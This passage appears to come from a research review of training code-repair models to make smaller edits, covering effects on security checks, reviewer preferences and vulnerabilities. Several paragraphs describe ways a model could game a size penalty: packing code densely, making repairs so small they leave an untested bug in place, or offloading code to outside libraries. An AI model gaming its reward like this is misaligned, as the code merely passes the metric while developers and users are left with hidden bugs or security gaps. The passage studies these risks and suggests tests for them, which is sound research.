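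Security checks are harder to protect, because no simple rule separates useful checks from useless ones. Suppose a model fixes a one-token bug in a 100-token function that opens any file an outsider names, and also adds a 30-token check to block private files. If no test covers the check, Zhu and colleagues' formula lowers the score from 0.1 to about −0.13, three-quarters of the way to the score for a failed repair, so training with that score would discourage adding the check.

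None of these studies counted security checks before and after training. The nearest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, whose model trained with the full score added far fewer branches and loops in its repairs than the version trained on correctness alone. A check is usually a branch, so training with the full score probably removed some checks, but it is unknown whether any of them were useful. Some of the planted bugs had removed or altered a check for unusual input, so the training also taught the model to restore a check when a test required it.

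Size penalties can also protect existing checks. Ke and colleagues describe a function that rounds a number supplied as text but rounds halves the wrong way. The model trained only for correctness rewrote the whole function and dropped its branch for empty input, while the model trained with the size penalty corrected two lines and kept the rest. That branch was useless because an earlier line already fails on empty input, but a rewrite can just as easily drop a check that works.

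The effect on security may therefore depend on the code the model starts with. In a mature program with years of repairs, avoiding rewrites should preserve protections whose purpose the model doesn't understand, but in a hastily written prototype with few checks, it would leave security gaps open.

Only some methods of penalizing large changes need a known correct fix, and they need it only during training, so they can still be used on new bugs that have none. CROCODIL uses the size of the developer's edit, and PAFT needs corrected programs to copy from. PRepair instead compares a model's attempts only with one another, and BoostAPR uses the size of the patch itself.

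Even in Zhu and colleagues' score, the known minimal fix only determines how large a correct repair has to be before it scores below a failure. The fix is the same for every attempt at a task, so it doesn't affect how the passing attempts rank against each other.

When a known fix is available, comparing the size of an agent's patch with it is safer than comparing the text. *BoostAPR* found that 41% of its correct repairs shared less than half their tokens with the developer's patch. A score based on similarity to the developer's text would have penalized many of these repairs, and in a direct comparison, the model trained on such a score solved fewer tasks.

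A model could also satisfy a size penalty by writing dense code, though how easily depends on what the penalty counts. Putting five statements on one line reduces the line count but not the token count, so it would not help under Zhu and colleagues' score. CROCODIL's measure includes lines, but Zhong and colleagues run a standard formatter before comparing the code, which undoes much of the packing.

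The published measurements show no sign that the trained models wrote denser code. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning led to less excess editing than preference training or training on selected repairs, whether they counted tokens, lines or changes to the code's structure. When they added a penalty for complex code, the excess edit distance tripled to 0.151 and the repairs became more complex.

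Human reviewers' preferences seem to match the finer measures of size. Zhu and colleagues asked three experienced developers which of two correct repairs was easier to review. In 95% of the cases with a clear majority, the developers chose the one with the smaller excess edit distance. Yang and colleagues found that the number of changed characters also matched reviewers' preferences well, while the number of changed lines did little better than chance in cases where the measures conflicted. Their reviewers were told to favour repairs without unnecessary changes, so some agreement was inevitable. Still, a company that trains or judges its agents by changed lines is probably using one of the weaker measures.

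A model might also make repairs that are too small. After Zhu and colleagues' supervised training, 21% of the correct repairs to unfamiliar bugs changed fewer tokens than undoing the planted bugs would have. Some of these repairs may be neat alternatives, but others may leave a planted bug in place because no test detects it, and the score would reward that.

An agent can also shorten a patch by calling an outside library. None of these studies reports this, but it would be unlikely in short, self-contained functions, so the lack of reports is weak evidence about agents that can install packages. A developer could guard against it by counting new dependencies separately or requiring a person to approve them.

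### Effects on vulnerabilities

None of these experiments reports how many vulnerabilities the models introduced before and after training. Their tests check whether a repair works, and most of the functions are too small to have a realistic attack surface. A smaller edit gives an attacker less new code to search, but it could also be less secure than a larger one, as the file check example shows.

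If vulnerabilities fell in proportion to edit size, the results on real Java bugs would imply that repairs introduce 14% to 32% fewer vulnerabilities. This assumes that the code a model learns to leave out is as risky as the code it keeps, which nobody has tested.

Researchers could test whether training agents to make smaller changes improves security by running hidden tests for security requirements that the request does not mention. They would need to compare the agent with a version trained for correctness alone, because practice at passing tests could also explain any improvement. They would also need to count missing checks as well as new flaws, since a missing check can leave a program just as open to attack.
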